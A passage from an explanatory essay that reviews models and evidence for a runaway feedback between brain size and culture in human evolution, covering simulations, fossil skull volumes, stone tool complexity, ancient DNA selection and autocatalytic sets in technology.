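| Brain size and length of youth | −0.53 | 0.17 |
| Group size and length of youth | −0.21 | 0.22 |

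The first two rows are not independent for social learners. Muthukrishna and colleagues multiplied the tendency to copy by group size to match how field researchers count instances of copying, and the result correlates with group size at 0.98. The difference between the two columns is the more distinctive prediction. Large brains can also evolve in the model with little copying, a possibility that *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (2026) discusses for octopuses and their relatives.

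### Cultural drive

The biochemist Allan Wilson argued that inventive, imitative animals should evolve faster, and coined the term *cultural drive* for this effect. In *Runaway brain-culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*, Markov and Markov (2020) simulated a version in which accurate social learning lets traditions accumulate, and the accumulated traditions in turn favour better social learners. Their model tracks separate skills, which they call *memes*, while the 2018 model tracks a single quantity of knowledge.

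Each person in the simulation inherits a memory capacity, which starts at zero. Brain volume is 20 plus this capacity, and parents need two units of food for every unit of volume in a child's brain. People occasionally invent memes, copy them from random members of their group and forget each one with a probability of 2 per cent a year. Some memes are tricks that get their owner a larger share of the group's food. Others are hunting skills that get the group a larger share of the total food supply, and some are rituals that only waste energy.

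At first, people who are born with some memory have nothing to put in it, so selection keeps memory capacity close to zero. Eventually someone invents a useful trick simple enough to fit in the little memory that exists. Those who can learn it get more food, so memory capacity increases and the population can then retain the next trick. The food supply and the rules stay the same throughout, so the growth is a real runaway rather than a response to an outside push.

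Whether the runaway started depended on what people could invent and on how much groups competed:

- When tricks were the only useful memes, it started even if the whole population was a single group. Competition between groups led to smaller brains, because tricks only redistribute food within a group, while larger brains slow its reproduction.
- When hunting skills were the only useful memes, it failed without strong enough competition between groups. Everyone shares the benefit of a good hunter, but the hunter's parents pay for the brain.
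- When people could invent both, it started at every level of competition that Markov and Markov tried.

Useless memes never started the runaway feedback, and an early useless meme could delay it. Tripling the population led to larger brains and richer culture, but tripling the rate of invention had little effect or slightly reduced brain size. A larger population therefore helped mainly by keeping memes from being lost. Doubling the average lifespan raised the number of memes a typical person knew from about 16 to about 36.

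Brains stopped growing because each extra unit of memory added the same burden but less benefit than the last, since people needed more of their lives to fill it. Brains then shrank. Simple memes spread faster than complicated ones because they fit into more people's remaining memory. As they took over, a large memory became less useful, which favoured simple memes even more. Culture still became more effective overall, because the surviving memes were more effective for their size. The effect of constructions on ability therefore reversed, with culture favouring larger brains at first and smaller ones later.

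In another experiment, Markov and Markov made the ability to copy take up brain volume too. A perfect copier needed 30 extra units, which is more than the entire starting brain. The runaway still started under most conditions, and brains grew much larger than before. But much of the extra growth follows from the volume they chose to require, because nobody in this version could learn anything without some of it. They compare the ability to copy to language, which needs complex brain circuits but makes complicated ideas easier to pass on.

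People in the simulation can't improve a meme or combine it with another. The model therefore has no construction loop, and cultural growth slows instead of speeding up as it did in human history. Markov and Markov also set many values arbitrarily and used high mutation rates so that evolution would finish within 70,000 simulated years. The simulation shows that the feedback can run away, but we can't use it to estimate how quickly this would have happened in our ancestors.

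### When the environment is other minds

An alternative explanation, the *Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis*, is that people needed larger brains to outwit each other. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* treats this and the cultural explanation as the two main candidates for a runaway process in human evolution.

Mark Flinn, David Geary and Carol Ward (2005) argued for a version of this feedback in *Ecological dominance, social competition, and coalitionary arms races*, building on the work of the biologist Richard Alexander. Once our ancestors were good enough at finding food and avoiding predators, their most serious problem was other people, especially rival coalitions. Clever people make life harder for their competitors, so selection favours competitors who are cleverer still. The variables are mastery of the environment, competition between people and social intelligence.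 The process takes off when mastery is high enough for competition to become the main source of selection. It should slow down when the disadvantages of further brain growth outweigh the benefits, or when hunger, disease or predators become the main threat again. The argument has no equations, so it gives no estimate of the gain.

In the runaway that Rendell and colleagues simulated, selection for better builders ended once the resource was full. An arms race avoids this problem because rivals keep improving, so no fixed level of cleverness is enough. But the advantage comes from being cleverer than others, so if everyone improves equally, nobody gets ahead and everyone has a brain that needs more energy.

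Sergey Gavrilets and Aaron Vose (2006) turned the Machiavellian hypothesis into a mathematical model in *The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence*. Males compete for mates using strategies that they invent or learn from other males. Genes determine their memory capacity and learning ability, and increases in either reduce survival. For a long time both abilities stay low and new strategies disappear with their inventors. Then enough strategies survive to make learning worthwhile, and memory, learning ability and the number of strategies all increase together in what Gavrilets and Vose call a "cognitive explosion". The increase eventually stops because large brains reduce survival. The process takes about 10,000 to 20,000 generations.

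Markov and Markov argue, with some justification, that this model is a simple form of cultural drive. The explosion depends on males copying each other's strategies, and it would work in much the same way if they were learning to find food instead. Competition rewards cleverness, but the process keeps going because strategies accumulate.

McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012), in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, modelled a process closer to a pure arms race. Their players had small artificial neural networks as brains and played games in which they could cooperate or exploit each other. Selection for good decisions favoured greater intelligence, and intelligent strategies then created selection for still more intelligence in others. The changing environment consists entirely of the other players' behaviour, so the feedback does not depend on anything the players build.

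*Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* (2017) objects to the Machiavellian hypothesis on the grounds that it is hard to see why primates would live in close groups if this mostly meant being exploited. In Flinn, Geary and Ward's version of the hypothesis, a possible answer is that a person who leaves the group has to face rival coalitions alone.

### Adding up the energy

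These models all measure brain size in arbitrary units, so they can't predict whether the result would be a human brain or one half the size. Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner (2018) addressed this in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* with a model that uses kilograms and units of energy. A kilogram of brain needs about 313 megajoules a year for maintenance, compared with 30 for a kilogram of ordinary body tissue. At that rate, a 1.3-kilogram brain uses about 270 kilocalories a day.

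The model follows females from birth. Genes determine how much of their energy goes into growing the brain, the reproductive tissue and the rest of the body at each age. Part of the brain's energy goes into learning and remembering skills, which bring in more energy. A female can use these skills in four kinds of challenge: alone against the environment, with a partner against the environment, alone against another individual, or with a partner against another pair.

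*Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) describes how the researchers fitted the model. They took most of the values for energy use from measurements, adjusted several other values by hand to match human growth, and then searched for the mix of challenges that best reproduced adult brain and body size. For *Homo sapiens*, the best mix was 60 per cent ecological challenges faced alone, 30 per cent cooperative challenges and 10 per cent competition between groups, with no competition between individuals. For Neanderthals, it was 80 per cent ecological and 20 per cent cooperative.

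These shares come from a fit, not from measurements of how anyone spent their time. The fit adjusts three shares (the fourth follows from the others) to match two numbers, adult brain size and adult body size, so a good match is only weak evidence that the shares are right.

The fitted model counts against the social explanations in two ways. Competition between individuals produced arms races in brain size, but the energy that large brains require kept these from leading to a stable human-sized brain and body. Cooperation made brains smaller, because individuals could rely on their partners' skills instead of spending energy on growing larger brains of their own.

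Human-sized brains also required the energy gained from extra skill to diminish slowly. In the version of the model where extra skill soon stopped bringing in much more energy, brains did not grow as large as ours. González-Forero suggests that culture could explain the slow decline, since skilled people in a knowledgeable population always have something left to learn. But the model assumes the slow decline and does not include culture.

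### Growth without direct selection

In *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (2024), González-Forero used the same model to follow evolution over time and found that the brain expanded even though selection never acted directly on its size. Survival in the model depends only on age, and fertility depends only on the mass of mature ovarian follicles, the structures that release eggs, so selection acts directly only on the follicles.

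A mutation that sends more energy to the brain in childhood can still spread. The girl who carries it learns more, gets more energy as an adult and can grow more follicles later in life. The mutation becomes more common because of the extra follicles, and the larger brain comes with it. In simplified form, brain size changes by

Δb = ι × (L₁β₁ + L₂β₂ + …)

where each β is the strength of selection on follicles at a particular age, each L is the genetic association between brain size and follicles at that age, and ι depends on the supply of mutations. If every L is zero, brain size doesn't change. Lande's equation for a peahen's preference has the same form, but a stronger preference increases selection for long tails, while larger brains in this model don't increase selection for follicles in the same way.

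Large brains are still useful in the model because they help females get energy, and González-Forero reports that selection favours larger brains once these indirect effects are counted. Direct selection is absent because he assumes that only follicles affect fertility and nothing affects survival. He acknowledges that researchers could add direct selection for cognitive ability to the model. Muthukrishna and colleagues make a similar assumption. In their simulation, a larger brain is only harmful by itself, and larger brains spread because of the knowledge they can hold.

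González-Forero first evolved a population under conditions that produce brains and bodies like those of *Australopithecus*, an early human relative. He then switched to the conditions fitted to *Homo sapiens*, with more ecological challenges, less cooperation and slowly diminishing returns to learning. Adult brains immediately grew to about 0.6 kilograms without any genetic change, and then evolved to about 1.3 kilograms. Brain size stopped increasing when no available genetic change in energy use could increase follicles further. The brain could even disappear under the same conditions if the ancestors had small bodies.

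González-Forero changed the conditions once, and the population took hundreds of steps to adapt, so this long increase isn't evidence of runaway feedback.

### Where the models disagree

The models differ most clearly on the effect of difficult environments. If Flinn, Geary and Ward are right, brains should have grown fastest after people had largely overcome hunger and predators. In González-Forero's model, difficult ecological problems that people solve alone are the main cause of large brains, so growth should slow when those problems become less important.

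They also disagree about competition for mates. For Gavrilets and Vose, it drives the whole process, but Muthukrishna and colleagues find that cumulative culture rarely evolves when a few individuals have most of the offspring. Evidence about ancient mating systems could therefore help decide between them.

Cooperation leads to smaller brains in González-Forero's model but to some of the largest in Markov and Markov's, because the two models represent groups differently. In Markov and Markov's simulation, groups with better hunters take food from other groups, grow and split, so skills that benefit the group can spread. González-Forero's population isn't divided into lasting groups, so a partner's skill mostly reduces the need for one's own. Which model is closer to the truth depends on how much early human groups competed and how often people moved between them.

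The models also differ on the order of events. Markov and Markov predict that brains grow while culture is still crude, and that culture keeps improving after brains have stopped growing or begun to shrink. In González-Forero's model, adult skill is proportional to brain size, so it can't keep rising while brains shrink. In the simulation by Muthukrishna and colleagues, knowledge and brain size also rise together among social learners, with a correlation of 0.99. Brains do shrink for a time in that simulation, but only early on, when social learners first take over from animals that learn alone.

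The simulations by Muthukrishna and colleagues, Markov and Markov, and Gavrilets and Vose all contain a closed genetic loop. Inherited ability affects how much knowledge the population keeps, and that knowledge affects which genes selection favours. McNally and colleagues' model also has closed feedback through genes, but the feedback comes from rivals' behaviour rather than from anything people construct. Flinn, Geary and Ward describe a similar feedback in words.

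González-Forero's model leaves room for a genetic feedback loop through culture but doesn't include one. Larger brains increase skill, but the population's skill doesn't affect how quickly the returns to learning diminish, because he sets that in advance. To close the loop, the model would need another equation for how each generation's skills add to the knowledge available to the next.

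## Does the record of human evolution show a runaway?

If brains and tools drove each other in a runaway, the record should show both advancing in the same periods, at an increasing rate. With fine enough dating, each gain in tools should come before a gain in brain size, which should come before the next gain in tools. Growth should have levelled off once food or some other limit brought the loop gain down to one.

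Whether brain growth sped up can depend on the scale used to measure it. A brain that grows by 10 per cent every 100,000 years adds more millilitres each time, but its growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps stand for equal proportions. A runaway with a fixed gain eventually follows such a line, but so does natural selection without feedback if it enlarges a trait by the same proportion in every generation. A curve that bends upward even on the logarithmic scale is better evidence of a runaway, although an outside pressure that kept getting stronger could also produce such a curve.

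### Three million years of skulls

Brains don't fossilise, but the space inside a skull is a good guide to the size of the brain it held. Typical volumes for some of the *hominins* (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees) are:

| Species | Approximate dates | Skull volume (ml) |
|---|---|---|
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9 to 2.9 million years ago | 450 |
| *Homo habilis* | 2.4 to 1.5 million years ago | 500 to 700 |
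| *Homo erectus* | 1.9 to 0.1 million years ago | 600 to 1,200 |
| *Homo naledi* | about 300,000 years ago | 465 to 610 |
| *Homo floresiensis* | 100,000 to 50,000 years ago | 430 |
| Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* | last 400,000 years | 1,350 to 1,500 |

Du, Zipkin and colleagues (2018), in *Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent*, fitted six statistical models to hominin skull volumes from 3.2 to 0.5 million years ago. The models included a random walk, steady growth and a long standstill broken by a jump. Steady growth on a logarithmic scale was by far the best fit.

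Average brain size can rise because brains get larger within each species, or because large-brained species appear and small-brained ones die out. The genetic loop operates among members of one population, so it should enlarge brains within species. Du and colleagues attribute 88 per cent of the increase to growth within species if researchers divide the fossils into few species, and 64 per cent if they divide them into many. Most of the rest came from the arrival of early *Homo* around two million years ago and the later disappearance of smaller-brained relatives.

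Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, reached a similar conclusion from 285 skulls, using a method that also accounts for body size and how the species are related. They found that brains grew over time within species, but found no separate trend from one species to the next. Brains also grew faster in later species. The correlation between a species' date and its rate of brain growth was 0.74, or 0.9 without the Neanderthals, whose brains grew fastest. Püschel and colleagues note that this pattern fits a feedback between brain size and culture, technology, language or social life.

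Many of the inputs are uncertain. Of the 285 skulls, 184 had no body weight estimate, so the researchers drew plausible weights at random and repeated the analysis a thousand times with different weights, dates and family trees. The main result held up under this and under two dozen changes to the model. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* (2019), an earlier analysis by Miller, Barton and Nunn, also favoured acceleration, because models with accelerating evolution fitted clearly better than a steady trend. Robert Barton is an author of both papers, so they are not fully independent.

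Other researchers see long pauses in the record rather than a smooth curve. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, grouped skulls into 100,000-year periods and identified four phases. Brain size changed little from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, grew until 1.5 million years ago, changed little again until 0.7 million years ago, and then grew until about 10,000 years ago. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (2023) also emphasises repeated standstills, and argues that a trend driven by social or other processes within species should have been smoother.

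A standstill of 800,000 years is hard to explain by a runaway with a fixed gain, which should have kept going. The loop might have reached a limit that something later lifted. Cooking could have done this by getting more energy out of food. But two bursts of selection with unrelated causes would produce the same pattern.

People sometimes argue that the human brain grew too fast for ordinary selection. Du and colleagues tested this with a simple formula. If selection has strength β and a trait's capacity to respond is e, the trait grows over t generations by a factor of

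(1 + eβ)^t

If β is 0.28, the median from field studies that allow for correlated traits, and e is 0.00006, an estimate from living people, brains should grow by a factor of 1.2 over 300,000 years, or about 11,100 generations. At that rate a brain of 450 ml would reach 1,350 ml in about 1.8 million years, but the real increase took closer to three million. Growth within species was slower than predicted in every interval except the one from 1.7 to 1.4 million years ago.

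So we don't need runaway feedback to explain how fast brains grew. Du and colleagues suggest that selection for larger brains came in episodes, with standstills or random drift between them. We still need to explain why the change went in the same direction for so long, and a feedback loop is one possible reason.

### Toolmakers whose brains stayed small

*Homo naledi* lived in southern Africa when other humans had brains more than twice as large. Archaeologists have not linked any tools to it, so it may never have been part of a feedback loop between brains and technology.

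*Homo floresiensis* is a harder case because it did make stone tools. It stood about a metre tall and lived on the Indonesian island of Flores, where toolmakers had arrived by about a million years ago. If it descended from *Homo erectus*, as many researchers think, its brain shrank in a population that kept making tools. If it descended from an earlier species with a smaller brain, its brain stayed small through an even longer period of toolmaking. Food on a small island may have been too scarce to support a larger brain. Püschel and colleagues found that the two small-brained species didn't change their overall result.

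Tools and small brains also went together outside Flores. At Nyayanga in Kenya, archaeologists found teeth of *Paranthropus*, a heavy-jawed group of hominins, alongside stone tools about 2.9 million years old. *Paranthropus* brains were still only about 500 ml when the group died out more than a million years later. Key (2026), in *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*, counts up to 15 kinds of hominin that overlapped in time with early stone tools of this type. Not all of them necessarily made such tools, but if even a few small-brained species did, making simple tools was not enough to raise the loop gain above one.

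### What happened to tools in the meantime

The oldest known stone tools, from Lomekwi in Kenya, are about 3.3 million years old. Oldowan tools, mostly simple sharp flakes struck from a hand-held stone, appear from about 2.9 million years ago. Acheulean tools, mainly large hand-axes and cleavers, appear from about 1.76 million years ago, and people were still making them more than a million years later.

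Such long periods of little change could mean that people repeatedly lost the craft and reinvented it. In *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, Key, Williams and colleagues (2025) looked for gaps between dated Oldowan sites in Africa and found none long enough to suggest a loss. If the craft did survive throughout, people passed it on but added very little to it.

Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, tried to date when toolmaking became too complicated for one person to invent. They counted the steps in each method of making stone tools and compared them with the steps in tools made by chimpanzees and other primates, by inexperienced people and by random flaking. Methods from before 1.8 million years ago had one to six steps, within the range of these comparisons, according to ASU News' *ASU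 study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024). Methods from then until about 600,000 years ago had four to seven steps, slightly above that range in some cases. Later methods had five to 18.

Setting these counts beside Gingerich's phases gives a rough test of whether brains and tools grew together:

| Million years ago | Brain size | Steps in making stone tools |
|---|---|---|
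| 3.2 to 2.0 | little change | 1 to 6 |
| 2.0 to 1.5 | growth | 1 to 6, then 4 to 7 after 1.8 |
| 1.5 to 0.7 | little change | 4 to 7 |
| 0.7 to 0.01 | growth | 4 to 7, then 5 to 18 after 0.6 |

Both periods of brain growth include a step up in toolmaking, so the timing matches fairly well. The sizes of the changes don't match, though. Brains had roughly doubled, to about 1,000 ml, before stone tools clearly exceeded what one person could work out alone. Cumulative culture in Paige and Perreault's sense therefore came too late to explain the first doubling, although simple tools could have contributed by providing more meat and marrow.

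Counting steps may also miss early culture. Wood, hide and plant fibre rarely survive, and a hand-axe can take few steps to make but require long practice. Learned knowledge about where to find food leaves no tools. The simplest methods barely changed, from four steps to five, so the increase after 600,000 years ago was in the most complicated things people made.

The fossil record is far too coarse to show whether brains and tools changed in alternation. A period of 100,000 years contains about 3,700 generations, so a feedback loop could repeat many times without the fossils showing which change came first. Key describes the same problem for the hand. A small bony projection in the palm stabilises the middle finger when someone grips a heavy tool. The oldest known example is 1.42 million years old, later than the first hand-axes. Hand-axes could have favoured the projection. Alternatively,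 people might have needed it before they could make hand-axes, with older examples still unfound because very few hand bones survive from this period.

An outside pressure such as climate change could also have made brains grow and tools improve together. Will, Krapp and colleagues (2021), in *Different environmental variables predict body and brain size evolution in Homo*, compared fossils from the last million years with reconstructions of past climate. Temperature was a major predictor of body size. Brains were larger in less productive environments such as steppe and grassland, but environmental measures explained little of the variation in brain size. This weakens the case that climate was the main cause of brain growth, but doesn't identify the cause. Key connects the pattern with hunting large animals, which would make tools and cooperation part of the explanation again.

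### Would better tools have favoured better teaching?

Experiments on living people can test one link in the loop, which is whether teaching and language make toolmaking much easier to learn. If they do, natural selection would have favored both in a population that depended on stone tools.

Thomas Morgan and colleagues (2015) had 184 adults learn to make Oldowan flakes in chains, with each learner then tutoring the next. In two of the five conditions, learners either studied only finished flakes or watched their tutor work. In the other three, the tutor could also help directly, for example by correcting the learner's grip, or could gesture, or could talk. Teaching improved performance on six measures, especially when the tutor could talk, but watching alone did not. Gestures roughly doubled the chance that a single blow produced a usable flake, and speech roughly quadrupled it. Morgan and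 colleagues suggest that poor transmission could explain why Oldowan tools changed so little for some 700,000 years.

Later experiments disagree about the role of speech, so the evidence linking toolmaking to speech is weaker than the evidence linking it to teaching in general. Cataldo, Migliano and Vinicius (2018), in *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language*, found that learners taught by speech alone did worse than those taught by gesture alone or by both together, and concluded that speech probably evolved for reasons unrelated to toolmaking. Lombao, Guardiola and Mosquera (2017), in *Teaching to make stone tools*, compared imitation, gesture and speech in 30 novices and interpreted their results as support for a technological origin of language.

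All these learners were modern people who had used language since childhood, and some may have found it strange to learn without it. The experiments also support only half of the loop, the claim that better communicators make better tools. They can't show that better tools gave good communicators more surviving children.

Brain scans hint at a faster route. Key describes work by Erin Hecht and colleagues, who scanned people as they trained to make Acheulean tools. The wiring between regions at the front and side of the brain changed as they learned. People whose wiring in one of these areas was already better organised made better tools. Changes through practice belong to the learning loop, so a link between toolmaking and the brain is not necessarily evidence for the genetic loop.

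### Do other primates fit the pattern?

Humans are a single case, so researchers also look for the same associations in other primates. *The reach of gene–culture coevolution in animals* (2019) describes a study by Sally Street and colleagues (2017) that used databases covering 184 species. After correcting for how much each species had been studied, they found that species with more reported social learning had larger brains, longer reproductive lives and larger groups. They argued that large brains and long lives promoted reliance on culture, which then favoured still larger brains and longer lives.

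Alex DeCasien and colleagues (2017) compared more than 140 species and reached a different conclusion. When they accounted for body size and how closely the species were related, diet predicted brain size but several measures of social life did not. Fruit eaters had larger brains than leaf eaters, perhaps because fruit provides more energy or because finding it requires more memory. A later reanalysis, *Why big brains?* (2021), also found that brain size was most consistently associated with diet, but it found some support for a link with social life.

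The choice of measure explains part of this disagreement. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, reviewed 44 published analyses. They found that social life and cognition were consistently associated with absolute brain size and with the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, while diet and life history were consistently associated with brain size relative to body size. In addition, DeCasien and colleagues tested group size and mating systems rather than social learning, so their result doesn't directly contradict that of Street and colleagues.

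Even a perfect correlation between ability and the stock of constructions would not establish a loop. In the two-equation model, ability settles at c/d times the stock, so species that differ only in the outside push s fall on a rising straight line. This holds even if a is zero, which means that ability adds nothing to construction and there is no loop. Comparing living species shows only where each has ended up, and a loop with a gain of 0.2 can leave the same correlation as one that ran away and hit a limit.

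Studies of individual animals can reveal more about the direction of causation. *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* cites research on wild baboons in which females' foraging skill at about a year old predicted how well they reproduced over their lives. Baboons are weaned around that age, before they have spent much time learning from the wider group. In this one case, the useful skills seem to have depended little on later social learning.

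### Have genes changed faster since people began to farm?

John Hawks and colleagues (2007) argued that human adaptation accelerated greatly within the last 40,000 years. They examined 3.9 million genetic variants in living people for signs of recent selection and found far more than a constant rate of adaptation would produce. If selection had always been that common, people today would have less than a tenth of the genetic diversity they have. They attributed the acceleration to population growth, which produces more new mutations, including useful ones, and to changes in culture and ecology, which create new selection pressures.

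DNA from ancient skeletons now allows a more direct test. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) analysed DNA from 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East, 10,016 of them for the first time. They tested whether each genetic variant became steadily more or less common over time, beyond what the ancestry of the people sampled could explain. They found strong evidence of selection at 479 places in the genome and estimated at least 3,800 cases in total. Earlier studies of the region had found a few dozen at most, and 20 of 38 previously reported cases did not meet the new threshold.

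Selection on immunity and on the heart and metabolism was stronger in the Bronze Age than before farming. Akbari and colleagues suggest new diets, larger populations and closer contact with domestic animals as causes. Human constructions therefore probably changed selection on many genes, not only the one for lactase persistence. Akbari and colleagues also point out that if selection had been this widespread for tens of thousands of years, populations would differ genetically much more than they do. Either the pressures kept changing direction, or selection became more common.

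These findings support Hawks's claim only in part. At most about a third of the favoured variants look like new mutations that selection has spread steadily since they arose. Many of the others are too old to have come from the new mutations that population growth supplied. Directional selection accounts for only about 2 per cent of all changes in the frequency of variants. Most ancient DNA comes from the last 10,000 years and from one part of the world. *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA* (Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson, 2026) covers five world regions with a smaller sample of 7,244 people and reports 31 signals of selection.

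Faster genetic change could still have nothing to do with intelligence. The variants with the clearest signs of selection affect immunity far more often than chance, but they affect mental and nervous-system traits no more often than chance. But when Akbari and colleagues added up the tiny effects of many variants, they found that the total that predicts higher intelligence test scores today rose by about 0.74 standard deviations over 10,000 years. The totals for income and years of schooling rose too.

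That is the closest thing in ancient DNA to selection for greater ability, but it is hard to interpret. For most of that time, nobody took tests or went to school. Many of the same variants also lower the risk of type 2 diabetes, so selection may have acted on metabolism instead. The schooling result held up when the researchers used effects measured in East Asians, so it is probably not an artefact of European ancestry. That still doesn't show which trait selection favoured. The researchers found no trend in variants associated with brain volume.

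The timing also counts against a genetic runaway in recent history. These scores rose mostly before about 2,000 years ago, and the trend then fades towards zero. In Iceland over the last century, selection has favoured variants associated with less schooling. Technology has grown enormously in the last 2,000 years, so its recent growth doesn't seem to depend on these genes.

### Did brains stop growing, or shrink?

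The growth that tripled the size of our ancestors' brains has clearly stopped. The average for *Homo sapiens* reached about 1,500 ml late in the last ice age and is closer to 1,350 ml today. Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues (2021) studied nearly a thousand fossil and modern skulls to find when the rate of change in brain size shifted. They found that growth sped up about 2.1 and 1.5 million years ago, and that brains began to shrink only about 3,000 years ago. They proposed that people had begun to store knowledge outside their heads and make decisions in groups, so each person could manage with a smaller brain. They compared this with ants, which divide work and information among the members of a colony.

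If they are right, constructions had begun to replace ability instead of selecting for it. The effect of constructions on brain size would then have changed from positive to negative, as it does in Markov and Markov's simulation.

Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski (2022) reanalysed the data and found no such decrease. More than half of the skulls came from the last century, and very few came from the period when the decrease supposedly began. Complex societies also arose at very different times in different places, so it is hard to use skulls from around the world to test how those societies affected brain size. Villmoare and Grabowski concluded that brain size had not changed for at least 30,000 years, and perhaps for as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed. DeSilva and colleagues replied in 2023 that brains have shrunk, and that the open questions are when and why.

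The evidence that human brains shrank 3,000 years ago looks weak, because a change in which skulls people collected can easily appear in a statistical analysis as a change in brain size. An older and slower decrease remains possible, especially since bodies also became smaller after the ice age. Ancient DNA gives little support to recent selection for smaller brains, at least in West Eurasia, but doesn't rule it out.

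The prediction that growth would reach a limit therefore holds whether or not brains shrank, but this is weak support for a runaway, since nothing grows forever. The evidence reasonably supports acceleration across the whole period, but the long standstill before 700,000 years ago counts against a single runaway with a fixed gain. Brains seem to have grown in roughly the same periods as stone tools developed, but the prediction that brains and culture would grow together fails for cumulative culture during the first doubling of brain size, unless that culture used materials that have rotted away. Nobody can yet test whether brain growth and tool development alternated.

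The best candidate for a runaway is the period after about 700,000 years ago, when brains grew again and toolmaking became much more complicated. No one has measured the loop gain, even for this period. A weaker feedback, with a gain below one and repeated pushes from outside, is at least as plausible, because some toolmakers had small brains and brain size evolved at an ordinary speed.

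## Can tools and institutions multiply without genetic change?

Human brains have not grown in the last 10,000 years, but people make far more kinds of things than they did then. Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, estimate that there were perhaps several hundred kinds of tool in Europe late in the last ice age, thousands in Mesopotamia 5,000 years ago, and billions today. These numbers are guesses, but genetic change could not explain the increase even after any reasonable correction. Most of it must have come from what people learned and from what their existing tools helped them make.

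### Sets whose members help make each other

A catalyst is a molecule that speeds up a chemical reaction and comes out of it unchanged. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman suggested in the 1970s that life could have begun when a collection of molecules started to catalyse each other's production. Hordijk and Steel (2018), in *Autocatalytic Networks at the Basis of Life’s Origin and Organization*, call this an autocatalytic set and define it by two conditions. Every reaction in the set must have a catalyst that either comes from the set or is available in the environment. The reactions must also be able to build everything they use, step by step, from a *food set* of basic ingredients in the environment.

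For example, suppose the environment supplies two building blocks, a and b, and three reactions are possible:

- a + a → aa, with ab as the catalyst
- b + b → bb, with aa as the catalyst
- a + b → ab, with bb as the catalyst

The three molecules keep each other in production, although none of them copies itself. If bb stops forming, ab loses its catalyst, and then aa does too.

A smithy can work the same way, with iron as the food set. Tongs hold the hot metal while the smith forges a hammer, the hammer shapes an anvil, and the anvil supports the next pair of tongs. Neither set can start at full speed, because at first it has no catalysts. Hordijk and Steel point out that at least one reaction has to happen slowly without a catalyst. Similarly, the first smith could have used a stone as a hammer.

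The definition of autocatalytic requires a closed loop but specifies no rates, so an autocatalytic loop can grow or shrink. If each tool wears out after helping to make half of the next one, a full turn of the smithy's loop multiplies the stock by one eighth, whereas if each helps to make two, the stock multiplies by eight.

Chemists have built autocatalytic sets in the laboratory, including one with nine short protein fragments and one with 16 RNA molecules. In simulations with random catalysts, such sets become likely once each molecule catalyses between one and two reactions on average.

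Hordijk and Kauffman (2022), in *Emergence of Autocatalytic Sets in a Simple Model of Technological Evolution*, ran a similar test for technology. Their simulated economy starts with ten goods, adds new ones by combining up to four existing goods, and stops once there are more than 1,000. Each good has a small chance of helping to make any other, as hammers, conveyor belts and computers do in real economies. When each good helped to make five or six others on average, about half of the runs contained an autocatalytic set. This threshold is higher than in chemistry, partly because each good has only one recipe, while many reactions can produce the same molecule.

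When a set appeared, it was usually large from the start. In one run with more catalysis, a set appeared at step 190 and included 337 of the 405 goods. Six steps later, it included almost all of the 1,144 goods that existed by then. Removing a single good usually made little difference, but in a few cases it destroyed nearly the whole set.

In the simulation, mutual help is likely to arise in a large economy. The simulation can't show how much faster this makes the economy grow, because new goods appear at the same rate whether or not anything helps to make them. Hordijk and Kauffman go too far in concluding that these results strongly support the view of the economy as an autocatalytic set, since they assigned the catalysts at random and used no economic data.

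### Species, goods and ideas

Cazzolla Gatti, Fath and colleagues apply the idea to species in *Niche emergence as an autocatalytic process in the evolution of ecosystems* (2018). They argue that each new species creates niches for others, so diversity produces more diversity. In their version, a "reaction" is one species eating another, and a "catalyst" is a species that helps another reproduce without being eaten. For example, trees give birds somewhere to nest, bees carry pollen and gut bacteria help animals digest food.

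The definition still works with this looser meaning. A computer could check whether a food web contains an autocatalytic set, given a list of its species, meals and helpers. Cazzolla Gatti and colleagues argue that a complete ecosystem most likely does, but they don't check. The numerical thresholds no longer apply, because they depend on how many routes lead to each product and on how the catalysts are distributed.

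Some of their examples also stretch the meaning of a catalyst. Aphids can live on plant sap because bacteria inside them supply amino acids that the sap lacks. The amino acids are an ingredient the aphids need to live on sap at all, whereas a reaction without its catalyst still happens, only slowly. The basic definition also covers only help, but species harm each other too. Ants, for example, protect aphids by attacking the ladybirds that eat them. Hordijk and Steel do mention extensions that include molecules that block reactions.

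In *On the emergence of ecological and economic niches*, Cazzolla Gatti, Koppl and colleagues (2020) make the same argument about goods, where a niche is a potential market. The car created markets for petrol stations and driving schools. But it also ruined the market for carriages and harnesses, so the number of niches grows only if new goods open more than they close. They also infer that technological change is "not something we do; rather, it happens to us". This doesn't follow, because a feedback loop can depend on people's decisions, and it would stop if they decided not to invent or buy anything new.

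*Autocatalytic networks in cognition and the origin of culture* (Gabora and Steel, 2017) uses autocatalytic sets to explain how cumulative culture began. The elements are ideas and memories, and a "reaction" is a thought that turns some of them into a new one. An idea acts as a catalyst if it prompts such a thought. The food set is what people take in from the world and from each other. In this account, early human minds held mostly separate ideas. Once enough of these could prompt and change each other, they formed a connected network that could keep producing new ideas. *Modeling a Cognitive Transition at the Origin of Cultural Evolution using Autocatalytic Networks* (Gabora and Steel, 2020) applies this account to the change from simple flakes to hand-axes.

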